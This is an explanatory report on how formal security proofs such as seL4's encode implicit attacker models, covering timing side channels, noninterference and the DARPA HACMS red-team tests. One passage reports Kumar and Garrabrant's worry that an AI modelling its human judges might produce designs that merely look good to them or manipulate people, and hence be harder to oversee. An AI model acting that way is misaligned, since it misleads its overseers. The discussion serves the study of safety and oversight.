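# Security specifications as implicit threat models in formally verified systems

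## What does a proof about a system say about attackers?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system does what a precise description requires. Engineers write the description in logic, model the system in the same logic, and construct a proof that a computer can check line by line. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys how far this method has been taken in security-critical systems, including operating-system kernels, hypervisors (the software that lets several operating systems share one machine), web browsers, and a system for managing academic conferences.

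Proofs about security are harder to interpret than most. Unlike a proof that a program sorts lists correctly, a proof that a program keeps a secret depends on whom the secret is kept from, and whoever writes the proof has to decide what that person can do and see.

### One small program

Take a program that guards a computer account. It holds a stored password of eight lower-case letters and compares it with whatever eight letters a visitor types:

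```
check(guess):
    for i from 1 to 8:
        if guess[i] differs from stored[i]: answer "reject"
    answer "accept"
```

A specification is a statement in logic of what a system must and must not do. Here it might require that, for every stored password and every guess, the program returns "accept" if the two are equal and "reject" otherwise. The proof applies to a formal model, not to the program running on a real computer. The model is a mathematical description of the program, the machine and the environment, in which a password is a sequence of eight symbols and one round of the loop is a function from one state to the next.

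Nobody could prove the claim by trying every case, since there are 26<sup>8</sup>, or about 209 billion, possible passwords and as many possible guesses for each. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual alternative, which is to find an invariant: a property that holds at the start, survives every step, and excludes a violation. The invariant for the password checker is that whenever the loop reaches position i, all the earlier letters have matched. This holds at position 1, where there are no earlier letters, and it continues to hold because the loop moves forward only after a match. It also ensures the right answer, since the loop exits early only when it finds a mismatch and reaches the end only when every letter has matched.

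A program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects the argument. The checker is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that nobody has proved correct but that must be correct for the proof to apply to the real system. For the password program, the base also includes the compiler, the operating system and the processor, unless someone has verified those too.

Kang and Kim list four conditions that a safety proof depends on but does not establish. The checker must accept only genuine proofs. The logic must be consistent, since anything can be proved in an inconsistent logic. The definitions must capture what people mean by safety, and the model must match the deployed system. The condition on the checker matters in practice. In 2026 the maintainers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed a bug in its core that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later three more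 that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of those three to prove a contradiction in two separate ways. Running a proof through a second checker written by other people can help catch such errors, but it does not help if the definitions miss what people mean by safety or the model does not match the deployed system.

So far the specification contains no attacker. A security claim also needs a threat model, which states what needs protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do and see. The attacker model is the part that covers what the attacker can do and see. In *Formal Methods for Security*, Basin (2021) says that any formal analysis of security needs an attacker model, along with a specification of the system and of the properties it should have, and that analysts sometimes write the attacker model down and sometimes leave it implicit in their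 method. In Basin's example, access controls may protect information on a disk from someone attacking over the network, but not from someone who removes the disk and reads it, including deleted files. One can't say whether the information is secure without knowing which of these attackers to worry about.

Suppose the visitor to the password checker can type any guess and see the reply. It is reasonable to require that the visitor learn nothing beyond that reply. More precisely, for any guess, if two stored passwords would produce the same reply, everything the visitor can observe must be the same for both. The observation function is the part of a specification that defines what the attacker can see of a run. The requirement holds trivially if this function includes only the reply, but fails if it also includes the running time. Given the guess "azzzzzzz", the loop runs twice before rejecting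 if the stored password is "aaaaaaaa", but only once if it is "baaaaaaa". A visitor who can measure this difference can find the first letter in at most 26 tries, then the second, and so on, needing at most 208 guesses instead of 209 billion.

This is a side channel, a route by which information leaks through a physical effect such as timing rather than through the intended outputs. According to Openwall, a computer-security project, the early time-sharing system TENEX leaked passwords through timing in the same way, one character at a time, and paging (moving blocks of memory to and from disk) made the leak worse. The proof of correctness above would still have succeeded for such a program.

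### Secure in which sense?

People mean different things by "secure", and Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, a paper on what proofs about software are worth, set out three definitions. A system might be secure if it can

1. withstand the attacks that people actually carry out over some fixed period;
2. withstand all possible attacks; or
3. withstand all attacks that are feasible for attackers with specified powers of computation and observation.

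A system's history shows whether it has withstood actual attacks, and much of practical security has developed in response to such attacks. Morris and Thompson's *Password Security* presents the Unix password scheme as the result of countering observed break-in attempts. But a system can also have no recorded breaches because nobody cared to attack it, and a proof about the program cannot establish whether anybody will.

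Murray and van Oorschot suspect that non-experts take "proved secure" to mean that a system can withstand all possible attacks. In February 2018 they counted over 8,300 pages on Google that mentioned seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the second result for "seL4 proofs" was a page explaining that the proofs do not guarantee this. A theorem cannot provide this kind of security, because proving something about every attack first requires a definition of an attack. The theorem does not cover acts that nobody thought to include in that definition, even if an attacker could carry them out.

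That leaves attackers with specified powers. A 2017 workshop report for the US National Science Foundation described formal methods as proving a system secure against all possible attacks, "up to modeling assumptions". Murray and van Oorschot point out that this qualification limits "all possible attacks" to those that conform to the model, so the report's claim also fits the third definition.

A proof about a system applies only to a model of that system. Murray and van Oorschot rely here on an older distinction between deductive statements, which follow from axioms by logical rules, and inductive statements, which rest on observation of the world. A proof is deductive, but the claim that a particular laptop will resist a particular attacker is inductive. Observation therefore cannot refute a proof, even when the real system is broken. The Rowhammer attack, for example, changes a memory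 cell without writing to it. An attacker can use it to get into a verified system while every theorem remains true, including theorems about a model in which only a write can change a cell.

Van Oorschot and Cormac Herley had argued earlier that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions, which seems right. Someone assessing the password checker no longer has to study the loop and can focus on whether an attacker could time it. Testing doesn't narrow the doubt in the same way. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, supports a claim of security only if the deployed program never reaches a state that the tests missed, and any sizeable program almost certainly will. But a proof helps only if the assessor can find its assumptions, and some of them are very hard to see.

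### A processor without a clock

Murray and van Oorschot give an example from processor verification. ARMv7 is an instruction set, the basic operations a processor offers to software, and is common in embedded devices. ARMv7 processors run ordinary programs in a restricted user mode and reserve privileged modes for the operating system. In *Machine Assisted Proof of ARMv7 Instruction Level Isolation Properties*, Khakpour, Schwarz and Dam (2013) proved that arbitrary, unknown user programs can run isolated from one another and from privileged software, and that the processor enters privileged modes only in a controlled manner. They used the proof assistant HOL4 and a model of ARM from the University of Cambridge. The model's builders had tested it extensively against real ARM processors, and according to *Secure System Virtualization* (2020), which uses it to verify a hypervisor, it also covers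 relevant effects of the unit that translates memory addresses.

The attacker comes into such a proof in a rather indirect way. The model represents the machine as a record, with named fields for memory, registers, operating mode, control flags and so on, and executing an instruction turns one record into another. The usual technique, which Barthe traces to Goguen and Meseguer, is to choose a relation that holds between two states when the attacker cannot tell them apart, and then to show that every step preserves it. Schwarz and Dam (2016), in *Automatic Derivation of Platform Noninterference Properties*, who later automated much of this work, give the condition in full. Let $R(s_1, s_2)$ mean that two states agree on everything the attacker can see, and let $P$ collect the preconditions, for instance that the processor is in user mode. Suppose one step takes $s_1$ to a new state $t_1$ with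 result $v_1$, and $s_2$ to $t_2$ with result $v_2$. Then for all $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$R(s_1,s_2) \wedge P(s_1) \wedge P(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R(t_1,t_2) \wedge v_1 = v_2 .$$

If two machines differ only in what the attacker cannot see, the same is true after each executes one user-mode instruction. By induction, as long as the preconditions still hold, no sequence of user-mode instructions of any length reveals the secret to the attacker. This is noninterference, the property that changing secret inputs never changes what an attacker can observe.

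The formula specifies what the attacker can observe only through $R$, and $R$ can refer only to fields in the record. In the model that Khakpour and colleagues used, a user-mode instruction affects registers, physical memory and a few other pieces of processor state. The model has no field for time, so two runs that agree on all the visible fields count as indistinguishable even if one took twice as long. Murray and van Oorschot conclude that one must therefore assume the attacker cannot measure time. This assumption comes entirely from the missing field, since no axiom in the model states it.

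Schwarz and Dam left timing out deliberately. They say outright that they do not treat it, and almost all large proofs about information flow also set it aside. Readers of that statement know to ask about timing, while readers who have only the formal model must notice that it is missing from about 7,000 lines of HOL4. Other projects describe the threat model in prose. *The Secrets Must Not Flow* (2025), which concerns large codebases that run cryptographic protocols, describes an attacker who can replay messages from one session in another and build messages of unbounded size, but who can obtain signing keys only by observing or constructing them, never by guessing. Readers can judge for themselves whether to accept the assumption about guessing, which is sensible for long random keys but would be reckless for passwords.

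The ARM model has another, less worrying gap. ARM's manual leaves some results "UNKNOWN", meaning that they can vary from moment to moment and from chip to chip, but the formal model represents them with one fixed constant. Whether this inaccuracy matters depends on what one wants to prove. One could almost certainly prove in the model that a given instruction always returns the same unknown value, but that theorem, though sound, would be useless as a guide to any actual chip. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that the gap harms the isolation proof, because the manual also forbids such values from revealing anything that a program could not otherwise obtain.

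### What the writer of a specification has to know

A reader has to know something about processors to notice the missing clock. Noticing other assumptions takes other kinds of knowledge, and three of these kinds matter throughout this report.

Capability knowledge is knowledge of which actions an interface permits. For example, whoever specifies the password checker should know whether a visitor can keep guessing forever or gets locked out after a few failures. They can often find this out by reading the code.

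Physical knowledge is knowledge of how hardware and the physical environment behave. For example, the loop takes measurably more time when it runs for more iterations, but the program text does not contain this fact.

Incentive knowledge is knowledge of what people want and how they are likely to act. There are 209 billion possible passwords of eight lower-case letters, but people choose passwords they can remember and type. According to *Cracking the Passwords of Early Internet Pioneers* (2019), Stuart Feldman, who wrote the Unix tool make, used "axolotl", and Brian Kernighan, another Unix contributor, used a string of three characters from adjacent keys, typed twice. An attacker who understands people will try words and keyboard patterns first. A theorem that treats all passwords as equally likely will therefore overstate how long it takes to break into the account, and studying the interface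 or the physics would not reveal the error.

Murray and van Oorschot instead sort the assumptions behind proofs by whether anyone can enforce them. Environmental assumptions are those that the people deploying a system can make true by configuring it properly. Defenders control neither attack-model expectations, which concern what adversaries can do, nor domain hypotheses, such as the hypothesis that hardware performs to its specification. Murray and van Oorschot keep expectations about attackers separate partly because of what they call a moral hazard: someone whose proof fails can make it succeed by assuming a weaker attacker. For example, the leaky password checker becomes provably secure if the visitor is assumed to have no stopwatch. An expectation about attackers may rest on any of the three kinds of knowledge, whether of the interface, the physics or what people are like.

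### Proving without knowing about people

In 2019 Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that AI safety researchers should put more effort into designs that work well without human models, meaning models of what people prefer or of how they think and behave. One reason was that such systems are easier to audit. If a system with no information about people designs a transit network that looks good to human judges, that is decent evidence that the network is good, whereas a system that models the judges may have found a design that merely looks good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant also argued that bugs are more dangerous in a system with human models, because it can fail in ways that depend on what people value, or manipulate them. They worried too that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might behave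 like an agent with its own aims. By 2021 Garrabrant's main argument was about oversight. He thought it should be easier to check that a system is not thinking about people at all than to check that its thoughts about them are harmless. Rohin Shah's main objection was that the approach gives up too much usefulness. A system needs a great deal of information about what people want to pick out the behaviour they want from all possible behaviour, and a system with that information is already modelling them. Shah doubted that developers would refrain from building the more useful systems.

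Proving software correct seems to suit the kind of AI that Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, since they gave theorem proving as an example of a complex task independent of humans. One hypothetical example is a mind-ignorant prover, an AI that proves theorems and knows science and engineering but has no models of people or of itself. AI systems already write machine-checked security proofs, so the proving half of the job is plausible. But *ShannonProver* (2026), which presents a system for automating cryptographic proofs, warns that users may mistake an accepted proof for an unconditional guarantee about a deployed system. The guarantee extends only to the formal statement, its assumptions and the trusted tools, so users still have to review the specification and the theorem statements themselves.

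So someone must specify what the prover should prove. Kumar and Garrabrant made the general point that either people or systems without human models would have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones. For the password checker, a prover that knows nothing about minds could plausibly work out that a visitor can keep guessing and can time the replies, but it would have no reason to try "axolotl" before any other string. It is unclear how much of a real security specification such a prover could write, and how much depends on knowing what people want. The answer may well differ between a kernel, which has to contain whatever code runs on it, and a payment network whose participants follow the rules only while doing so is profitable.

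## What does the seL4 kernel's proof assume an attacker can do?

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with the processor's full privileges, so anyone who takes it over controls the whole machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that they contain thousands of faults, based on typical rates of one to three bugs per thousand lines.

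A microkernel keeps only the functions that need full privileges and runs the rest, such as file systems and device drivers, as ordinary programs isolated from one another. An attacker who takes over the camera driver therefore controls nothing else. The microkernel itself can still have bugs, and commercial microkernel systems such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities. But a microkernel can be small enough to verify. seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of C, and in 2009 it became the first kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires.

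A program running on seL4 can affect the world outside itself only through capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that combines a reference to some object with a set of rights over it. One thread cannot stop another, for example, unless it holds a capability to that thread. (The word has a different sense in "capability knowledge".)

### From the specification down to machine code

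The abstract specification describes what each system call, or request from a program to the kernel, does to the kernel's state. The proof of functional correctness shows that the C code never behaves in a way the specification doesn't allow. On some platforms a further proof shows the same for the machine code relative to the C code, so nobody there has to trust the compiler. If $B(x)$ is the set of behaviours of $x$, then

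$$B(\text{machine code}) \subseteq B(\text{C code}) \subseteq B(\text{specification}).$$

The proof already rules out many familiar attacks, such as crashing the kernel with an overlong input or overwriting a return address to run the attacker's own code inside it, because they require behaviour that the specification does not contain.

A functionally correct kernel can still be insecure, because its specification might let every program read every other program's memory. seL4's developers warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean", so they also proved security theorems about the specification. A theorem that forbids certain state changes carries over to the code through the inclusions above. Confidentiality theorems take more care to carry over, because confidentiality is defined by comparing runs.

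### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

The security theorems refer to an access-control policy, which divides the system into components and lists what each may do to the others. Sewell and colleagues, in *seL4 enforces integrity* (2011), proved two theorems about such policies. The first, authority confinement, is that no component ever gains rights beyond those in the policy. If $\text{auth}(s)$ is the set of rights that exist in state $s$, $\pi$ is the policy, and $s'$ is any later state, then

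$$\text{auth}(s) \subseteq \pi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{auth}(s') \subseteq \pi .$$

The second theorem is integrity. In simplified form, suppose component $A$ runs and takes the system from $s$ to $s'$. For every object $o$,

$$s(o) \neq s'(o) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi \text{ allows } A \text{ to modify } o .$$

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) gives an example with two components, $A$ and $B$, where $A$'s only right is to send messages to $B$. $A$ can change only itself, $B$'s message buffer and the state of $B$'s thread. It can still send false data, and the theorem does not protect $B$ from acting on it.

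Availability means that one component cannot deprive another of its resources. For memory, this follows from an unusual design in which the kernel has no memory pool of its own after start-up. A program that wants the kernel to create something, such as a new thread, has to supply the memory from its own allocation, so it cannot use up another program's. Availability is harder to guarantee for processor time. A newer version of seL4 can impose strict time budgets on programs, but its verification is unfinished, and Heiser expects it to be complete in 2027.

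Confidentiality came in 2013, when Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, published what they believed was the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel. The theorem is a form of noninterference. It divides programs into domains, and the policy specifies which domains may send information to which. Let $s \sim_d t$ mean that states $s$ and $t$ agree on everything domain $d$ can observe, and let $u \leadsto d$ mean that information may flow from $u$ to $d$. If $u$ is the domain now running, and one step takes $s$ to $s'$ and $t$ to $t'$, then roughly

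$$s \sim_d t \;\wedge\; s \sim_{\text{sched}} t \;\wedge\; (u \leadsto d \Rightarrow s \sim_u t) \;\Rightarrow\; s' \sim_d t' .$$

The condition on "sched" requires both states to agree on whose turn it is. If $u$ holds a secret key and may not send information to $d$, the key can differ between $s$ and $t$ and $d$ will still see the same thing in $s'$ and $t'$. If $u$ may send information to $d$, the theorem guarantees that $d$ sees the same thing only when $u$'s own observations also agree in $s$ and $t$. The policy can therefore let a key influence the radio through an encryption component but not directly.

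### The attacker in the theorems

The theorems hold for every program, so nobody had to describe the attacker's program. It could make millions of system calls with nonsensical arguments, be written by someone who has read all of the kernel's source code, or be an entire copy of Linux under an intruder's control. The attacker's skill, luck and motives make no difference.

Whoever builds the system, not the attacker, chooses the access rights and must make them match the policy. The software for one autonomous aircraft can involve tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a mistake in distributing them could break the isolation. seL4's developers provide a language for describing the intended distribution and, for some configurations, a verified program that sets it up at boot.

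Confidentiality imposes stricter conditions than integrity. According to seL4's developers, it holds between the domains of a special scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. The 2013 proof requires those domains to take turns on a fixed schedule, because otherwise a program could signal to another by choosing when to give up the processor. It also requires system builders to disable all interrupts except the timer's, since a device's interrupt could arrive during another domain's turn and reveal the device's activity. Drivers must poll their devices instead. The integrity theorem may still apply to a system that relies on ordinary interrupts, but this confidentiality theorem does not.

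### The attacks left out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. Most of them concern parts of the system that an attacker might try to exploit.

The proofs assume that the kernel's assembly code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling hardware directly. If one of those lines failed to save or clear a register, a hostile program might find another program's data there. The developers have reviewed this code by hand, but the proofs don't rule out such a bug.

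The proofs also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and that nobody has tampered with it. This rules out an attacker who irradiates the chip, changes its clock speed, or exploits a mistake in the processor's design. It also rules out Rowhammer, which changes memory cells without writing to them, even though that attack needs no physical access. A program can trigger it by reading nearby memory very often, which the kernel permits.

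The proofs assume that the code for managing caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) prevents attacks such as a program reading a page of memory after the kernel has reassigned it. Caches hold copies of recently used data, and the TLB holds copies of recent address translations. When the kernel takes a page away from a program, it must also remove the old translation, or the program might still be able to read the page. The developers also proved the conditions they thought necessary for the kernel's accesses to its own memory to behave normally, but they could not use the proof checker to confirm that they had listed every condition.

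The proofs also omit about 1,200 lines of boot code. They start from a kernel that is already in memory and in a consistent initial state, so they don't cover an attacker who replaces the kernel before it starts or who benefits from a mistake in the boot code.

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. An attacker who controls the card's driver could make the card overwrite the kernel, bypassing the kernel's checks on ordinary programs. The proofs therefore assume that such devices are absent or well behaved. In practice, the driver needs its own verification, or the system needs an IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. But seL4's *Verified Configurations* says that none of the verified configurations takes the IOMMU into account. Even a driver without DMA can halt the whole system on some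 architectures by writing to a read-only device register.

The last assumption, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the hardware model includes every route by which information can travel, including side channels. seL4's developers acknowledge that this is false. The proof covers storage channels inside the kernel, where one program leaves a trace in kernel data that another can detect. It does not cover timing channels, so it assumes an attacker cannot learn a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. Researchers are working on "time protection" to close some timing channels.

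Experience suggests that problems are more likely to lie in the proof's assumptions than in the verified code. seL4's developers report no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations, including defects in the boot code and in their assumptions about hardware and compilers. The developers have an interest in reporting that the verified code has no defects, but they did not have to publish the defects they found elsewhere.

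### Giving attackers a head start

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself, while a "red team" of professional penetration testers tried to break in.

The programme had an explicit threat model. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes attackers who know everything about the system, including its source code, but have no physical access to it. The programme concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once, while physical attacks on the same scale would cost far more. It assumed correct hardware to keep the work manageable. The red team got a good deal of help, and its members even took part in design meetings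 (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*).

The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles. It took control of the quadcopter in flight after telling it to ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. According to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018), the team compromised the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory faults involving third-party components. The team could then have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

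After the first phase of rebuilding, the team had another six weeks with the quadcopter and found no way to break in over its wireless link. The quadcopter was not yet running seL4, although this result is sometimes described as a success for seL4. Its new software used a different verified operating system, rejected commands without proper authentication, and was written largely in programming languages that prevent memory errors.

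The second phase is better evidence about the kernel. seL4 now divided the communications computer into two partitions, one for critical software and one for Linux and the camera software. DARPA gave the red team root access (full administrative control) inside the Linux partition, so the team could run any code there, much like the attacker in the integrity theorem. In six weeks, the team destroyed the camera software but could not escape the partition or disrupt the flight of either vehicle.

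In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the helicopter while it flew with a safety pilot aboard. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. DARPA, which says two test pilots were at the controls, reports that they noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled. Participants at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference also failed to take over the quadcopter.

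These results are impressive, especially as the same team had easily beaten the original software, but they are less informative about the proof's assumptions. Radio jamming and physical attacks were out of scope, and the programme assumed the hardware was correct. The published accounts mostly concern attempts to take over or disrupt the vehicles, so they don't show how well seL4 would have protected secrets against timing attacks. In its final report, the red team found the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", which seems fair.

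DARPA goes further and says that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, but no complete proof of that existed. Most of the tool that turned the design into a working system had not been formally verified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also says that the link between the theorems and the security analysis of the whole aircraft remained informal. Both vehicles ran Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the real one. At the time, the proofs for the Arm version of seL4 with hardware support for virtual machines covered only functional correctness. The integrity and confidentiality theorems covered a version without that support.

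### Which platforms have which proofs

That gap has since closed on one platform. The table shows the main configurations in 2026, leaving out the version with time budgets.

| Processor | C code matches specification | Machine code matches C | Integrity and confidentiality | Hardware support for virtual machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor version | yes | no | no | yes |
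| 64-bit Arm | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 64-bit Intel | yes | no | no | no |

The machine-code entries follow Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. On Intel and RISC-V, the first column excludes the "fast path", an optimised route for common messages.

The newest security proof is for 64-bit Arm (AArch64). In March 2026, Heiser expected its confidentiality part by the middle of the year. Proofcraft, a company that maintains seL4's proofs, has since announced its completion in *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. This is the first configuration in which the security theorems cover virtual machines.

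Rerunning the old proof was not enough. In a summary for the 2026 seL4 summit, Proofcraft's Ryan Barry describes two kinds of object that the security proofs had not dealt with before, virtual processors and floating-point units. The kernel loads their contents into physical registers, which may keep their values when it switches from one program to another. A proof of confidentiality therefore has to consider whether the next program could learn anything from those values. The new hardware features added to what an attacker might observe, even though the policy's goal had not changed.

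The 64-bit Arm proofs still stop at the C code, so users have to trust the compiler. All the proofs assume the kernel uses a single processor core, although work on a version for several cores is under way. A product that runs seL4 on several cores, or on an Intel chip, may therefore have much weaker guarantees than the name seL4 suggests, so a buyer would have to check the exact configuration.

### What the authors had to know

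Much of the kernel's attacker model required knowing only what an attacker can do. The specification defines every system call, so it also defines everything a hostile program can ask the kernel to do. The DMA assumption required knowledge of the interface between devices and memory, which someone could learn from hardware manuals but not from the kernel's code alone.

The assumptions about hardware faults, caches and timing required knowledge of the physical hardware. Someone who knew only the interface would think repeatedly reading memory was harmless, and could not have predicted Rowhammer. Leftover values in registers are a borderline case, because they depend on how the chip works but manuals often describe them.

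The theorems required almost no knowledge of attackers' incentives, because they cover every program, whatever its author wants. HACMS needed some, because it excluded physical attacks based on a judgement about what attackers could afford to do at scale. Cofer and colleagues also drew their requirements partly from a public catalogue of known attack patterns.

They also had to decide what legitimate users want. They assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, even one that destroys it, because they thought it would be a mistake to limit in advance what the military could do with its own vehicle. The maker of a toy drone might reasonably choose the opposite. Because the specification allows authorised users to give any command, an attacker who steals an authorised user's identity can crash the aircraft without violating it.

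The proof makes some assumptions mainly because proofs take work. seL4's developers say they left out the assembly, the boot code and some hardware management to fit the limited resources of a research project, and that in theory others could verify these parts too. A prover that knows nothing about minds could plausibly do much of that work. It could also enforce a policy that keeps the camera software away from the flight controls. But someone would have to tell it that an attacker can be allowed to ruin the video feed but not to hijack the helicopter.

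## How can one definition cover every attacker?

Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced noninterference in *Security Policies and Security Models* as a general way of stating security policies. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. seL4's confidentiality theorem is based on this property.

### Comparing two runs

Most later work compares two runs of the same program. Let $p$ be the public input, $s$ the secret input, and $O(p,s)$ everything the attacker observes during the run. For a program whose inputs fully determine what it does, noninterference means that for every $p$, $s$ and $s'$,

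$$O(p,s) = O(p,s') .$$

Any two runs that agree on public inputs therefore look the same to the attacker.

An attacker uses an observation by applying some method $g$ to it, for example to guess the secret. If $O(p,s)$ and $O(p,s')$ are equal, then $g(O(p,s))$ and $g(O(p,s'))$ are equal too, however long $g$ takes to compute. Choosing inputs based on earlier replies doesn't help either, because the first reply is the same whatever the secret is, so the attacker's next input is the same too, and so on.

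Background knowledge makes no difference to what the program reveals. An attacker starts with some probability for each possible secret, and Bayes' rule updates each one according to how likely the observation would be if that secret were true. Under noninterference, the observation is equally likely for every secret, so the probabilities don't change. Noninterference doesn't make a secret hard to guess, so an attacker who was already nearly sure of it remains nearly sure.

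Jia's *Information Flow Type Systems* defines an attacker's knowledge as the set of starting states that fit everything the attacker has seen. If a program is noninterfering, running it never removes a possible secret from this set. The definition doesn't mention what the attacker wants or how they reason.

Goguen and Meseguer's original version deletes commands instead of changing data. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, $w_u$ what user $u$ sees after it, and $p_G(w)$ the same sequence without the commands from group $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with $u$ if, for every $w$,

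$$[[w]]_u = [[p_G(w)]]_u .$$

For example, if someone in $G$ creates a file, the system must still tell $u$ that no such file exists. This version hides whether $G$ did anything, while the two-run version hides the values of secret data.

### Proving it one step at a time

Both versions cover runs of any length, so nobody could check them case by case. Unwinding, the step-by-step technique behind the ARM isolation proof, replaces that task with checking conditions on single commands. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) gives three such conditions, and the ARM formula combined the first two. In the notation used here, $s \sim_u t$ means that states $s$ and $t$ look the same to user $u$, and $\text{user}(a)$ is whoever issues command $a$.

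1. Output consistency: if two states look the same to the person issuing a command, its output is the same in both.
2. Step consistency: if two states look the same to $u$, they still do after the same command runs in each.
3. Local respect: if $\text{user}(a)$ may not interfere with $u$, the command changes nothing that $u$ can see. That is, $s \sim_u \text{step}(s,a)$.

Suppose a machine has two counters. Alice can add one to counter $a$, and Bob can add one to counter $b$ or print it. Alice must not interfere with Bob. Two states look the same to Bob when they have the same value of $b$. Alice's command doesn't change $b$. In any two states that look the same to Bob, each command changes $b$ in the same way, and printing $b$ gives the same result. All three conditions hold, so Bob learns nothing about Alice's activity, however many commands are run.

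We can see why by comparing two runs that start in the same state, one with the full sequence of commands and one with Alice's commands deleted. Both runs execute Bob's commands, and step consistency keeps them looking alike to him after each one. Only the full run executes Alice's commands, but local respect ensures that Bob sees no change when it does. Output consistency then guarantees that Bob's output is the same in both runs.

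Suppose that Bob's print command displays $a + b$ instead. Output consistency fails, since two states can agree on $b$ and differ in $a$. Including $a$ in what Bob sees would restore output consistency, but Alice's command would then violate local respect, so no choice of relation can make this machine pass. Rushby also proved a converse, that suitable relations exist for every system that is secure in this sense, although someone still has to find them.

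### A loop that prints zero

The following program takes a secret number:

```
wait(secret):
    repeat secret times: do nothing
    print 0
```

Suppose first that the attacker sees only the output. Then $O(3) = O(5) = 0$, and every other secret also gives 0, so the program is noninterfering.

Suppose that the attacker can also count steps, with one step for each pass through the loop and one for printing. Then $O(3) = (0, 4)$ and $O(5) = (0, 6)$. The program is no longer noninterfering, and the attacker can recover the secret by subtracting one from the number of steps. The threat model is in the observation function, since only that function changed while the program and the definition of noninterference stayed the same.

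One can change the observation function by accident. If the proof treats each pass through the loop as a step and lets the attacker see the output after every step, then after four steps one run has printed 0 and the other has not. Step consistency therefore fails, even though the specification includes no clock. A proof of security against an attacker who sees only the final output must treat the whole call as a single step.

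Chong's Harvard lecture slides (2012) list other things to settle, such as whether the attacker sees memory as well as outputs, whether they watch throughout the run or look only at the end, and whether they can tell that a program has failed to stop. Morgan, in *The Shadow Knows*, considers a program that copies a secret into a visible variable and then overwrites it with 0. An attacker who watches throughout learns the secret, but one who looks only at the end learns nothing about it. Morgan assumes the attacker watches throughout.

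The model that Bell and La Padula developed for military systems had an omission of this kind. It lets people read only information at or below their clearance and write only at or above it. Rushby reports that two operations in their version for the Multics operating system nevertheless allowed leaks. The model protected the files but did not treat the table of access rights as something that could carry information.

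Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged this limit. They assumed that their output function included all the information the system gives users. They added that users can presumably learn things in other ways, but did not try to describe those ways. Later researchers have kept the definition and added to the observations it covers. According to Barthe, policies against side channels, including the "constant-time" rule for cryptographic code, require that a record of what each instruction leaks not depend on secrets.

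Whoever writes the observation function for the loop needs to know that extra passes take time (physical knowledge) and whether the attacker can measure that time (capability knowledge), but not why anyone would want the number.

### Why one run is not enough

Suppose someone inspects a log of one run, in which the secret was 3, the output was 0 and the program took four steps. They can't tell from the log whether the timing leaked anything, because that depends on how many steps the program would have taken with other secrets. If it takes four steps for every secret, the timing leaked nothing, but if it takes six steps when the secret is 5, the timing leaked information about the secret.

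Many familiar requirements don't have this feature. "The program never writes to the network after reading a file" is a trace property, a set $P$ of acceptable runs. If $T$ is the set of all runs a system can produce, the system satisfies the property when $T \subseteq P$.

Noninterference cannot take this form. Consider a program that always prints 0 and another that always prints 1. Both are noninterfering, so $P$ would have to contain all their runs, for every secret. A third program prints 0 if the secret is even and 1 if it is odd. Each of its runs is also a run of one of the other two, so $P$ contains them all, even though this program reveals whether the secret is even.

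Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named the more general kind of requirement in *Hyperproperties*. A hyperproperty is a set $H$ of sets of runs, and a system satisfies it when the set $T$ of all the system's runs is a member of $H$, so the runs are judged together. A limit on the average response time across all runs is another example, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

Two runs of a program can refute noninterference, although no single run can. To prove noninterference, one combines the program with a copy of itself with renamed variables, and proves that if the public inputs match at the start, the observations match at the end. This is a trace property of the combined program, so one can prove it by ordinary methods, such as finding an invariant. For the loop, a single run of the combined program with secrets 3 and 5 shows the difference in timing. Clarkson and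 Schneider generalised the method from two copies to any fixed number.

### Correct refinements that leak

Engineers often refine a loose specification into more detailed versions until they reach code. The usual rule is that each version may do only what the previous one allowed. This preserves every trace property $P$, because removing runs from a set inside $P$ leaves a set that is still inside $P$.

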